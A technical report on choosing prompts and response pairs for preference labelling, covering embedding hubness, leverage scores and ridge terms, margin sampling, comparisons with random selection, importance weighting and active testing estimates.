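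Sentence embeddings vary as much in skewness as hidden states do. Nielsen and Hansen tested four pretrained Sentence-BERT models, which embed texts so their meanings can be compared. Skewness ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on posts from online discussion groups, but was about 2 on Yahoo Answers questions and on news articles. All four models had trained on Yahoo Answers, which may explain the low figure for its questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a popular embedding model will work well on a new pool of prompts.

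Their discussion-group data also contained 268 blank texts. Ten of these each appeared on more than 100 nearest-neighbour lists, while 252 appeared on none, probably because identical texts tie for nearest neighbour and the search returns the same ten every time. Repeated prompts in a chat log could produce hubs in the same way, which is another reason to merge duplicates first.

For images, Salvy and colleagues found that 10% to 31% of points were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other point, depending on the dataset and embedding. The figure was 9% for a set of music embeddings. These numbers show how common the problem is, but they are not estimates for text.

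### What hubs do to coverage and density estimates

A labelled hub can make a pool look better covered than it is. If the Swahili medical prompts are scattered far from the centre, their nearest labelled neighbour may be an English hub about something else, and a measure that counts labelled neighbours would then treat them as covered. BAL-PM's coverage term has this weakness because labelling a hub lowers the priority of every prompt that has the hub among its nearest neighbours. Labelling a prompt that is not among any other prompt's nearest neighbours lowers no other prompt's priority.

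Hubs can reverse a conclusion about coverage, as an example with images shows. Image generators have a setting called guidance that makes their output more realistic but less varied, so turning it on should lower coverage of the real images. Salvy and colleagues found that turning it on instead raised a standard coverage score from 0.64 to 0.83. When they corrected the score for hubs, guidance lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55, as expected.

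Density estimates are even more fragile. The usual nearest-neighbour estimate divides by the distance to the power of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a prompt whose neighbours are 1% further away appears to be in a region 1.01^4096, or about 5 × 10^17, times sparser. Ranking prompts by distance avoids these ratios, although the ranking is still noisy. BAL-PM also avoids them, because Melo and colleagues set the dimension to 1. However, if distances differ by only a few percent, the part of its score that rewards isolation has almost no effect.

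Several methods correct for hubs by rescaling distances. The one that worked best in Salvy and colleagues' comparison, the iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (ICDM), repeats this step about ten times:

new distance = old distance × μ̄ / √(μ_x · μ_y)

Here μ_x is the average distance from x to its nearest neighbours, and μ̄ is the average of μ over all points. Suppose μ̄ is 10 and an isolated prompt has μ = 20. Its distance is 18 to a hub with μ = 5 and 20 to another isolated prompt with μ = 20. After one step, the hub is still 18 away, but the other isolated prompt is 10 away and becomes the nearer neighbour. On average over the image and music embeddings, ICDM reduced the share of points that appear on no other point's nearest-neighbour list from 20% to about zero. Scaling the vectors to equal length reduced it only to 12%.

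The evidence for text is more mixed. Nielsen and Hansen combined a similar correction with one that gives every feature the same distribution. On the discussion-group posts, this lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate by a relative 7% to 9% (for example, from 29.5% to 27.2%), but it barely changed the results on the other two datasets, where hubness was low. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that correcting for hubs in text search either substantially reduced accuracy or gave only limited protection against vectors planted near the centre.

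ICDM also makes gaps harder to find, because it evens out density and so removes the signal that marks some prompts as isolated. A developer could use the corrected distances to decide which prompts are neighbours, and the original distances to judge how isolated a prompt is.

### Leverage when features outnumber labels

Suppose a developer has 500 labelled prompts with 4,096 features each, and no prompt's vector is a linear combination of the others. Without a ridge term, the leverages add up to the number of independent directions, which is 500. No leverage can exceed 1, so all 500 must equal 1. A linear model with that many weights can fit every label perfectly. The only Swahili prompt therefore gets the same score as one of 80 near-copies of a coding prompt.

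Unlabelled candidates have a related problem when the ridge term k is close to zero. A candidate's score is then approximately the squared length of the part of its vector outside the labelled directions, divided by k. Any such part dominates the score, whether it reflects a new language or an odd way of formatting a list.

The effective dimension shows how close a dataset is to this situation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of X'X, which measure how much the labelled prompts vary along each direction, then

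effective dimension = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + k)

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its eigenvalue is much larger than the ridge term k, one half if it equals k, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. Suppose the 500 labels produce 10 eigenvalues of 1,000, 90 of 10 and 400 of 0.01, with zeros for the other 3,596 directions. The table shows the effective dimension for three values of k, and the leverage score of a candidate of length 1 that points along each kind of direction.

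| Ridge term | Effective dimension | Eigenvalue 1,000 | Eigenvalue 10 | Eigenvalue 0.01 | Eigenvalue 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.0009 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 96 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 464 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 91 | 1,000 |

With k = 100, the rule treats all but the ten strongest directions as nearly unmeasured. With k = 1, it treats the 400 weakest labelled directions as missing, like those with no data. With k = 0.001, it treats those 400 as partly measured and favors directions with no data over them by a factor of 11. The labels are the same in every row, so the ridge term determines which directions count as missing.

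The ridge term also determines how much the weak directions affect the scores. The average leverage of the labelled prompts is the effective dimension divided by 500, which is 0.19 with k = 1 and 0.93 with k = 0.001. The 400 weak directions account for only 0.04% of the prompts' total squared length, but they contribute 4% of the leverage with k = 1 and 78% with k = 0.001. With the smaller k, the scores mostly reflect tiny variations that may be noise.

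Leverage scores within a small group have the same weakness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a language model with extra reward for responses that differ from its other responses to the same prompt, and measures the difference by leverage in 256 dimensions. If a prompt has fewer than 256 responses and their vectors are linearly independent, every score would be 1 without a ridge term, so any difference between the scores depends on the ridge term.

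### Choosing the ridge term

The Bayesian reading of the ridge term suggests setting k to s²/τ², where s² is the variance of the label noise and τ is the size of a typical weight. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, the labels determine the weight along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 to within about 10 units. If typical weights are around 1, that estimate is useless, and setting k = 1 correctly treats the direction as missing. If they are around 30, the estimate is informative, and k should be about 0.001.

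Developers rarely know the typical weight, but they can fit linear reward models with several penalties (k/2)·|w|² and use the k whose model best predicts held-out labels. But the held-out labels come from the kinds of prompt that already have labels, so they can't show whether a weak direction matters for Swahili. With only a few hundred labels, models with a wide range of k values may predict about equally well. It then makes sense to run the selection with several of these values and favour the prompts that rank highly every time.

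The value of k also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature multiplies the eigenvalues by four, so k must be four times as large to give the same ranking. A value of k copied from another paper or model is therefore meaningless unless the features have the same scale.

### Projection and whitening

Many methods compress the features before computing leverage. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. Applying it to the labelled prompts alone and keeping 100 directions would delete every direction that the labels lack, which defeats the purpose. Applying it to the whole pool is better, but it can still drop the directions that distinguish small groups. Swahili prompts make up 1% of the pool and coding prompts make up 70%, so if both groups differ equally from the rest of the pool, the direction that separates the Swahili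 prompts has only about a twentieth as much variance as the one that separates the coding prompts. Sampling equally from clusters before choosing the directions reduces this bias.

Random projection roughly preserves distances, so it doesn't affect small groups more than large ones. But it can hide new directions if the result has too few dimensions. If the 4,096 features of the 500 labelled prompts are compressed to 512, the labelled vectors fill 500 of the 512 dimensions. A candidate that was entirely outside the labelled directions then has only about 12/512, or 2%, of its squared length outside them. A ridge term of 1 largely fixes this by discounting the 400 weak directions, so that about 80% of the candidate's squared length still counts as new. The number of dimensions after projection should therefore be well above the effective dimension. This could be one reason ActiveDPO worked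 less well with projections smaller than 8,192 dimensions.

Neither kind of projection solves the problem of hubs. According to earlier work that Salvy and colleagues cite, hubness depends on how many dimensions the data really occupy, so removing dimensions reduces it only if doing so also discards information.

Whitening rescales the features so that the data vary equally in every direction. In the example, it would stretch a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 by 316 times as much as one with an eigenvalue of 1,000. This prevents a few strong features from dominating every distance, but it amplifies noise just as a very small ridge term does. A leverage score is the squared length of a candidate after whitening with A = X'X + kI, so a developer who whitens the features before computing leverage changes the effect of k and needs to choose it again.

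### Why the closest comparisons can be the wrong ones to label

Margin sampling picks the comparisons with the smallest predicted gap in reward. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove that it can do worse than random sampling when there are far fewer labels than features. They show that this happens even when the labels contain no noise and the rule uses the true boundary between the classes, so the common explanation, that early models are too poor to identify close cases, cannot fully account for it.

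In their set-up, one feature determines whether an example's label is +1 or −1, and the others are irrelevant noise. A very simple linear classifier shows why close examples are a problem. It multiplies each labelled example by its label and averages the results to get the weights. The weight on the relevant feature is then m, the average distance of the labelled examples from the boundary. The noise features don't cancel completely, and with n labels and d features their combined weight is about √(d/n). The ratio of noise to signal is

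√(d/n) / m

The same ratio appears in Țifrea and colleagues' error bound for logistic regression with random labels. Margin sampling picks examples with a small m, so it raises the ratio.

Suppose half the examples in the pool are 3 units from the boundary and half are 0.5 units away, the noise features have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer has 100 labels and 4,096 features. Randomly chosen examples are 1.75 units from the boundary on average, so the ratio is 6.4/1.75, or 3.7, and the simple classifier gets about 33% of new examples wrong. If the developer labels only examples from the closer half, the ratio is 12.8 and the error rate is about 45%, barely better than guessing.

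With many more labels than features, logistic regression can no longer use the noise features to fit the labels by accident. Examples near the boundary then help locate it precisely, and margin sampling needs fewer labels than random sampling. The theorems also assume that margin sampling picks most of the labels and that the classes aren't far apart. The gap widened when more of the pool lay near the boundary and narrowed when a larger share of the labels came from an initial random sample. Țifrea and colleagues report the same failure with logistic regression on real datasets from fields such as finance and chemistry.

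A preference pair fits this set-up if the feature difference is the example and the annotator's choice is the label. A linear reward model with 4,096 features and a few hundred labels is well within the range where margin sampling should struggle. In Zhao and Jun's experiment, choosing the closest comparisons started slowly and caught up as labels accumulated, as expected. Muldrew and colleagues' better results with large gaps also fit the theory, although they fine-tuned a whole language model, which the theorems don't cover. Belakaria and colleagues, however, improved on standard DPO with what amounts to margin sampling.

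A cautious developer could start with random pairs and move to close ones only when the number of labels clearly exceeds the effective dimension. To test whether the switch is worthwhile, the developer could label a few small batches of each kind and compare the resulting models on the same random held-out pairs.

### New prompts that look familiar

Leverage can only detect differences that the features record. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) apply leverage to a reward model's last layer to estimate how far each predicted reward might be from the true one. They argue that the layer's features are general because they come from pretraining on large amounts of text, so most of the uncertainty lies in the final weights that turn the features into a score. In a test with known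 rewards, high estimated uncertainty coincided with large errors. But their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and the argument fails if training on preferences has removed from the features a distinction that matters for new prompts.

This failure is called feature collapse. In the earlier example, a Swahili medical prompt had half its squared length in a direction that English medical prompts lack, so English labels could not bring its leverage below 0.5. If the developer trains the reward model on English pairs, for which language is irrelevant, that share might shrink to 1%. With 100 English medical labels and k = 1, the leverage would then be 0.02, close to the 0.01 of an English medical prompt. The rule would treat Swahili medical prompts as well measured, although nobody has labelled a Swahili answer.

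For known groups, the developer can train a small classifier to distinguish them using the reward model's features. If a classifier can separate Swahili from English prompts using the pretrained model's features but not the reward model's, the reward model has lost the distinction. For unknown groups, the developer can compute leverage with both sets of features and read the prompts that score high only with the pretrained model's. The developer can also label a few randomly chosen low-leverage prompts. Frequent reward model errors on these prompts would show that the scores are misleading.

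*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that leverage works on pretrained hidden states. The paper studies exploration, which encourages language models to try new kinds of response. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues generated many responses to each maths or coding problem and used greedy leverage selection to decide which to check first. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over each response and projected them to 512 dimensions. They measured efficiency by how many checks it took to find a correct answer. With Qwen 2.5 14B, leverage selection was over 50% more efficient than checking responses in random order on four of the test sets. Averaging over the response was more than twice as efficient as using the hidden state of its last token.

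The benefit depended on the quality of the representation. Stronger models almost always gained, while weak ones such as Qwen 2.5 0.5B gained nothing or did worse than random selection. The method also failed to help when the researchers made the model's sampling much more random. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel without being correct, the same weakness k-center has with nonsense prompts. The experiment favours variety more than preference labelling does, since one correct response was enough to succeed. It also involved selecting responses rather than prompts, so it doesn't show that leverage finds missing prompts.

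### Features that move after retraining

Retraining a model changes its features, so the information matrix from one round may not fit the next. Suppose feature 7 mostly reflects accuracy, and 80 labels have measured it. After retraining, feature 7 mostly reflects length. If the developer keeps the old matrix, a new pair that differs in length gets a score of 1/81, although no label has measured length.

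The solution is to run the labelled pairs through the new model and rebuild the matrix. For 10,000 pairs, this requires processing 20,000 responses again but no new labels. Scores for the unlabelled pool also need recomputing, which is a reason to select in several small batches. Shen, Sun and Ton's D-optimal rules, which used recomputed features, did better with frequent retraining.

Another option is to take the features from a model that doesn't change. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, DEPO, computes the features with the frozen starting model, so the comparisons from every round can be added up in one matrix. During training, it gives a bonus to responses that point in poorly measured directions. After three rounds, the model won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared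 with 40.1% for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1% for DPO without a bonus. DEPO draws its prompts at random, and the experiments didn't compare frozen with updated features, so we can't tell whether freezing them caused the gain. When Tuyls and colleagues use leverage in training, they avoid stale scores by starting a new matrix for every batch. Because that matrix leaves out earlier batches, it can't show which prompts the existing labels lack.

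Hubs can also change as a model trains. Nielsen and colleagues repeated their measurements on Pythia at several points in pretraining. On the mixed text, the number of hubs rose from 0 after 512 steps to 324 after 16,000 and 484 after 64,000, then fell to 404 by the end. Fine-tuning on preferences changes a model much less than pretraining does, but this result is a reason to measure hubness again after a major update.

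Frozen features don't drift or collapse, but they may omit some of what annotators care about, as Sun and colleagues' weaker results on helpfulness suggest. A reasonable approach is to use frozen features to track which kinds of prompt have labels, and the current reward model's features to choose between pairs of responses.

### Checks before sending a batch to annotators

1. Spectrum: Compute the eigenvalues of the labelled feature matrix and the effective dimension for ridge terms spanning a factor of at least 1,000. If the effective dimension is close to the number of labels, increase the ridge term. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, subtract the average vector and look for features that dominate.
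2. Hub counts: List each prompt's ten nearest neighbours and count the appearances. Read the biggest hubs, and merge any duplicates or blanks. If the skewness is above 3, test a correction. Above that level, Nielsen and Hansen's combined correction reduced classification errors on all three of their datasets.
3. Stability: Select the batch again with a different representation and a different ridge term. Two random batches of 200 from a pool of 100,000 would share 0.4 prompts on average, so an overlap of 20 is far above chance, but it still means that 90% of the batch depends on the settings. Compare topics and languages too, because two batches can cover the same group with different prompts.
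4. Reading: Mix the 50 top-ranked prompts with 50 random ones and have someone who doesn't know which are which mark the ones worth labelling. If the top-ranked prompts are mostly nonsense, unusual formatting or near-copies, fix the pool or the representation before paying for labels.

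## Whether selected prompts beat random ones

A prompt selection rule can pass every check on its scores and still do no better than choosing prompts at random. Published comparisons differ on how often this happens. The largest recent gains come from choosing which responses to compare, and there is less evidence that choosing prompts helps.

### A broad test with online DPO

The most direct recent comparison is *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which Oh and colleagues published in April 2026. They took 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. They trained Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, each for one pass on the preferred responses and then for 625 steps of online DPO, in which the current model keeps writing new responses during training.

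Like Muldrew and colleagues, Oh and colleagues first selected high-entropy prompts, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. In each setting, an automatic judge both labelled the pairs and compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The judges were DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (one built for safety) and three sizes of GPT-5.

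Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows six of the 27, each averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in points.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, selected |
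|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

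The benchmarks matter because a model can have a high win rate even when its responses have become useless. In one example with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

Selection seemed to prevent such collapses for Gemma on harmlessness, with both Beaver and DeBERTa as judges. Oh and colleagues suggest that it may stabilize training where it is prone to fail, but the evidence is weak. With Beaver, the random runs' benchmark changes had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost 28 points and the others lost nothing. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with selection. If each of these reflects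 a single failed run, that is six failures in 81 runs with random choice, compared with three with selection.

A round took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it. The extra time isn't worth it when a machine supplies the labels almost for free, but 64 human labels cost $6 to $45, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. If the processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.19, so selection would pay for itself by saving 3% of the labels, even at the lowest price.

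The study is strong evidence against relying on this rule. It is much weaker evidence about rules that look for uncovered groups, because Oh and colleagues tested no diversity-based method. They also used no human labels and no model above 7 billion parameters. They expect that selection may help even less with larger models, because their pretraining is stronger, but they didn't test this.

### Larger gains from choosing responses

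Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a much larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. But their method selects which responses to compare, not which prompts to use. It goes through 200,000 distinct prompts in random order, generates 16 responses to each, and picks the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagrees most. The paper lists prompt selection as future work.

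Part of the reduction in labels comes from learning online. Ordinary RLHF in this comparison collects every label on responses from the starting model, while the new method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. A version with the same frequent updates but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. This version is the fairer random baseline, and the full method's lead over it is smaller than its lead over ordinary RLHF.

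A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels and also judged the results. Asghari and colleagues project that their method would match ordinary RLHF with a thousandth of the labels, a million instead of a billion. This depends on extending a curve fitted to ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

Melikidze and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed. After DPO, models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap in quality beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Selection saved less data for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. With a large dataset, random pairs also did remarkably well under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, so changing only the training algorithm can change whether a selection rule beats random choice.

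Uncertain pairs worked well for Asghari and colleagues but gave poor results after DPO for Melikidze and colleagues. A likely reason is that DPO trains the language model directly on those pairs, while Asghari and colleagues use them to improve the reward model. They also train the language model on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest, so it still gets pairs with a clear gap.

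### Why experiments disagree

Repeated prompts in a pool make random selection easier to beat, which may explain part of BAL-PM's label savings. If 5,000 pairs were drawn at random from its Reddit pool of about 14,000 prompts, about 800 would repeat a prompt already drawn.

Random choice is harder to beat when the pool contains many examples that the model can't learn. Karamcheti and colleagues call groups of such examples collective outliers. Each example resembles others in its group, so a search for isolated points can miss the whole group. To find these examples, the researchers tracked the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout. The researchers read a sample of the unlearnable examples, and every one belonged to a recognizable group, such as questions that required outside knowledge.

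The selection rules picked outliers early, while random draws took them only in proportion to their numbers. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, and the removed examples were mainly outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool and smaller still when they removed a tenth. A developer can't obtain this saving directly, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool.

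The same diagnosis works on pairs that already have labels. After each pass through the data, the developer records the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. Pairs for which this probability stays below 50% are worth reading in groups. Some will have wrong labels, some will be contested, and others may depend on facts that the representation doesn't capture. If a selection rule keeps choosing pairs from one of these groups, the developer can limit that group's share of each batch until the cause is clear.

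The source of the labels also matters. Many of these experiments, including those in *Reviving The Classics*, use simulated labels. Asghari and colleagues drew each simulated choice at random from the predicted probabilities, which imitates noise but not groups of people who consistently want different things.

Studies also measure different outcomes, and a test of preference accuracy alone can miss a loss of general capability. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, grouped labelled pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one response. Training on the group with the weakest leanings raised preference accuracy by 3.33 points and lowered general capability by 0.08 points. Training on a group with stronger leanings raised accuracy by the same amount but lowered general capability by 0.84 points.

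Averages can also hide a benefit to rare groups of prompts. Halving the Swahili error rate in the example pool would lower the overall error rate by only 0.3 points, too small a difference to count as meaningful on Melikidze and colleagues' DPO benchmarks. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues report separate results for rare groups, so their experiments can't show whether selection helped any of those groups.

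### Small and large budgets

The best kind of prompt to label may change between the first hundred labels and the next thousand. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) explains this with a simple model in which some regions of the data take fewer labels to learn than others. The following example rescales the paper's numbers.

Suppose 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and the model learns the two kinds separately. After n labels of one kind, its error rate on that kind is e^(−n/100) for easy prompts and e^(−n/1000) for hard ones. The table shows how much one more label would lower the overall error rate after a random draw.

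| Labels so far | One more easy label | One more hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 points | 0.02 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 points | 0.016 points |

Easy prompts are the better choice until about 470 labels, after which hard prompts are better. Before that point, easy prompts are more common and quicker to learn.

Hacohen and colleagues designed TypiClust for the early stage. It selects typical examples to label. It reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels and a training method that also learned from unlabelled images, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. They found that atypical examples became more useful when there were many labels, as the model predicts.

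The switching point depends on how fast a model learns, so 500 labels might be a large budget for one reward model and a small one for another. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes finding out with SelectAL, a method that tests a low-budget rule and a high-budget rule against random choice on the developer's own data before settling on a strategy. Replacing both rules with different ones did not change SelectAL's decision at any budget.

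Hacohen and colleagues' model minimizes average error. A developer who cares about performance on Swahili prompts, apart from its effect on the average, can have good reason to label some from the start, even if labeling coding prompts would lower average error faster.

### When hard examples help

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, analyse how strongly to favour hard examples. They start with a rough model, the surrogate, which predicts the label of every candidate. They then draw each candidate with a probability proportional to

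[p(1 − p)]^α

where p is the surrogate's predicted probability of one of the two labels. Setting α to zero gives random selection, a positive α favours hard examples, and a negative α favours easy ones. With α = 0.5, an example at 50% is 2.3 times as likely to enter the sample as one at 95%. With α = 2, it is 28 times as likely.

They tested the rule on 34,345 street images, with a classifier that used 2,048 features to decide whether an image contained a car. Favouring hard images gave lower error than training on the full set, as long as they kept at least about 40% of the images. When they kept less than 30%, a mild preference for hard images (α = 0.5) did much better than taking only the hardest ones. Favouring easy images always did worse than random selection. But in simulations with only about two examples per feature, easy examples generally worked better than hard ones.

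A surrogate trained on 1,472 images was about as useful as one trained on 14,720, and the weaker surrogate even gave better results when the candidate pool was smaller. This is encouraging for a developer whose first reward model is poor, although the labels here were much less subjective than human preferences.

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) derives an extreme version of the same pattern for a linear classifier with N features, trained with squared error on noise-free labels. If the number of available examples, P, is much larger than N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P, compared with √(N/P) for training on all P examples. With 4,096 features, the developer would keep 8,192 examples, whether the full set contained one million or ten million.

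When there are fewer examples than features, keeping a share of the easiest examples works best if the difficulty score is accurate. With a less accurate score, keeping everything can work best. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) similarly finds that whether a small curated set beats the full data depends on the amount and quality of the data.

A reward model with thousands of features and a few hundred labels is in the scarce range, where these results give little support for seeking out hard prompts. Țifrea and colleagues likewise found that margin sampling fails with few labels. Dohmatob's theory concerns discarding examples that already have labels, so it doesn't directly show how many labels a developer would save. In the classification problems these theories cover, "hard" mainly means close to the boundary between two labels, so prompts from a missing group would count as easy if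 the model confidently got them wrong.

### When to weight selected labels

Selection changes the mix of prompts the model trains on. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 80% of coding and writing pairs but in only 30% of medical pairs, and the reward model applies the same length effect to all prompts. Medical prompts make up 5% of the example pool, so the best single prediction of how often annotators prefer the longer response is 77.5%. If selection makes half of the labels medical, that prediction falls to 55%. Collecting more labels with the same mix won't correct this shift.

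Importance weights return the prediction to 77.5%. Each pair's weight is its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the labels, so each coding or writing pair gets a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each medical pair gets 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

But a reward model with a separate length effect for medical prompts would learn the 80% and the 30% from either mix. The weights would then have no bias to remove, and they would leave the medical labels the developer paid for with little effect on the model. They would also add noise, because an average of 200 labels with these weights is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 110.

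Kolossov and colleagues prove that if selection moves the model's best fit away from the best fit for the whole population, the error generally doesn't shrink to zero however many labels the developer collects. They also prove that if selection leaves the best fit unchanged, weighting can multiply the error by any factor, depending on the data. In one of their examples, a linear regression has a single feature with values spread evenly around zero, and the developer can label 10% of the pool. The best weighted scheme has 25% less squared error than random selection, while labelling only the most extreme values, without weighting them, gives 63% less.

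It therefore makes sense to start without weights when training a large, flexible model, and to test them when training a small reward model on fixed embeddings. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' earlier finding that weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks. Any weights should reflect the target distribution. If the developer has decided that Swahili should count for more than its 1% share of the pool, weighting back to the pool would undo that decision.

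Weights can't represent prompts that had no chance of selection. A greedy rule gives most of the pool no chance, so exact weights don't exist. Weighting by group, as in the example, can substitute if every group has labels and the labelled prompts are reasonably typical of their group.

### Running the comparison in one's own collection

No published result can settle whether selection will work on a new pool, but a developer can test it during collection:

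1. Before selecting anything, draw a random test set and a separate test set for each rare group that matters. Label them and keep them out of all training and selection.
2. Run two loops from the same starting model. One labels the prompts that the rule selects, and the other labels an equal number of random prompts.
3. Use the same method to generate responses in both loops, and the same annotators and training settings. Mix the prompts together so that annotators can't tell which loop they came from.
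4. Train on each set with several random seeds and compare the results on the random test set, each rare group and a few general benchmarks.
5. Record the computing time and annotator time for each loop.

If the rule chooses both prompts and responses, a third loop with random prompts and selected responses will show which choice produced the gain. All the preference labels from the loops can go into the final training set, so the comparison mainly adds training.

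Running several seeds matters because training noise can be larger than the effect of selection. For Gemma on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, selection led by 21 points, but the standard error of that difference was about 16 points over three seeds. For Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback with GPT-5 mini, random choice led by 6.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is more convincing even though the lead is smaller. It is also useful to split the random labels into halves, train on each and compare the results, because changing the seed doesn't show how lucky a particular random draw was.

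The test set also has to be large enough. Suppose two reward models disagree on which response is better in 15% of test pairs. The standard error of their difference in accuracy is then about √(0.15/n), where n is the number of test pairs. With 1,000 pairs, that is 1.2 points, so a two-point gap could be chance. With 50 Swahili pairs, it is 5.5 points, and only a difference of about 11 points would be distinguishable from chance. To detect smaller improvements in Swahili, a developer needs to collect more test labels or combine results from several rounds.

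Selected prompts can take more annotator time per label than random ones because they are longer or need specialists. If each label takes 40% more time, a model trained on 200 selected labels should be compared with one trained on 280 random labels. Training models on several different numbers of random labels also shows how many labels selection saves. If 200 selected labels give the same accuracy as 300 random ones, selection saves a third of the labels.

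After the initial comparison, the developer can keep part of every batch random, perhaps 50 prompts in 200. Testing the current model on those 50 before training on them gives an estimate of its error that selection hasn't distorted. The random prompts can also reveal mistakes on prompts that the selection rule would never choose.

### When to stop

It helps to decide in advance how large a gain would justify selection and after how many rounds to judge it. A developer who checks after every round and accepts the first significant lead may mistake chance for a real gain. With five independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. If selection shows no useful gain by the chosen point, either overall or on the rare groups it was meant to help, random prompts are the better use of the budget.

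Whether to keep labelling depends on how quickly the error is falling. Suppose the error rate on the random test set is 34% after 500 random labels, 31% after 1,000 and 29% after 2,000. The gain from doubling the labels fell from three points to two, so if it keeps shrinking at the same rate, the next 2,000 labels will lower the error by about 1.3 points. The gain can become very small in a large dataset. When Karamcheti and colleagues doubled one dataset from 200,000 labels to 400,000, accuracy rose by 2%.

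Some groups may still benefit from more labels when the overall gain is low. For example, if errors have levelled off for coding but are still falling fast for Swahili, the developer can move the remaining budget to Swahili. If a group's error has levelled off but is still high, the developer should check how often annotators agree before buying more labels.

Low selection scores alone don't justify stopping, because the model may be confidently wrong about the remaining prompts. Labelling another random sample is a way to check.

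## Choosing test prompts to estimate a score

A random test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's score, but most of the labels go to prompts whose results were easy to predict. If a model fails on 5% of coding prompts, about 95 of every 100 coding labels will record a success. A developer can often get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where failures are harder to predict, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

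Suppose a newer model fails on 5% of the coding prompts in the example pool, 10% of the writing prompts, 30% of the English medical prompts and 50% of the Swahili ones. Its failure rate over the whole pool is 7.7%. As in the earlier example, an unweighted test with 50 prompts from each group would overstate that rate, giving about 24%.

Picking the hardest prompts distorts the result even more. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) selected 200 prompts from 35 benchmarks to estimate the overall scores of 18 models. The estimates were off by an average of 8% of the true score when the prompts were chosen at random, and by 68% when they were the ones that had been hardest for models. Picking hard prompts also distorts comparisons between models. If a developer tests only on prompts that one model failed, that model scores zero, and even a weaker model will look better.

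### Active testing and the LURE weights

Active testing chooses prompts at random but with unequal probabilities, then weights the results to remove the bias. If the rule makes a prompt twice as likely to enter the test as a uniform draw would, its result counts roughly half as much. The exact weights are more complicated because each prompt leaves the pool once the rule has drawn it. Farquhar and colleagues derived them for the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). With a pool of N prompts and a budget of M labels, the estimate is the average of each loss multiplied by its weight:

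v_m = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1]

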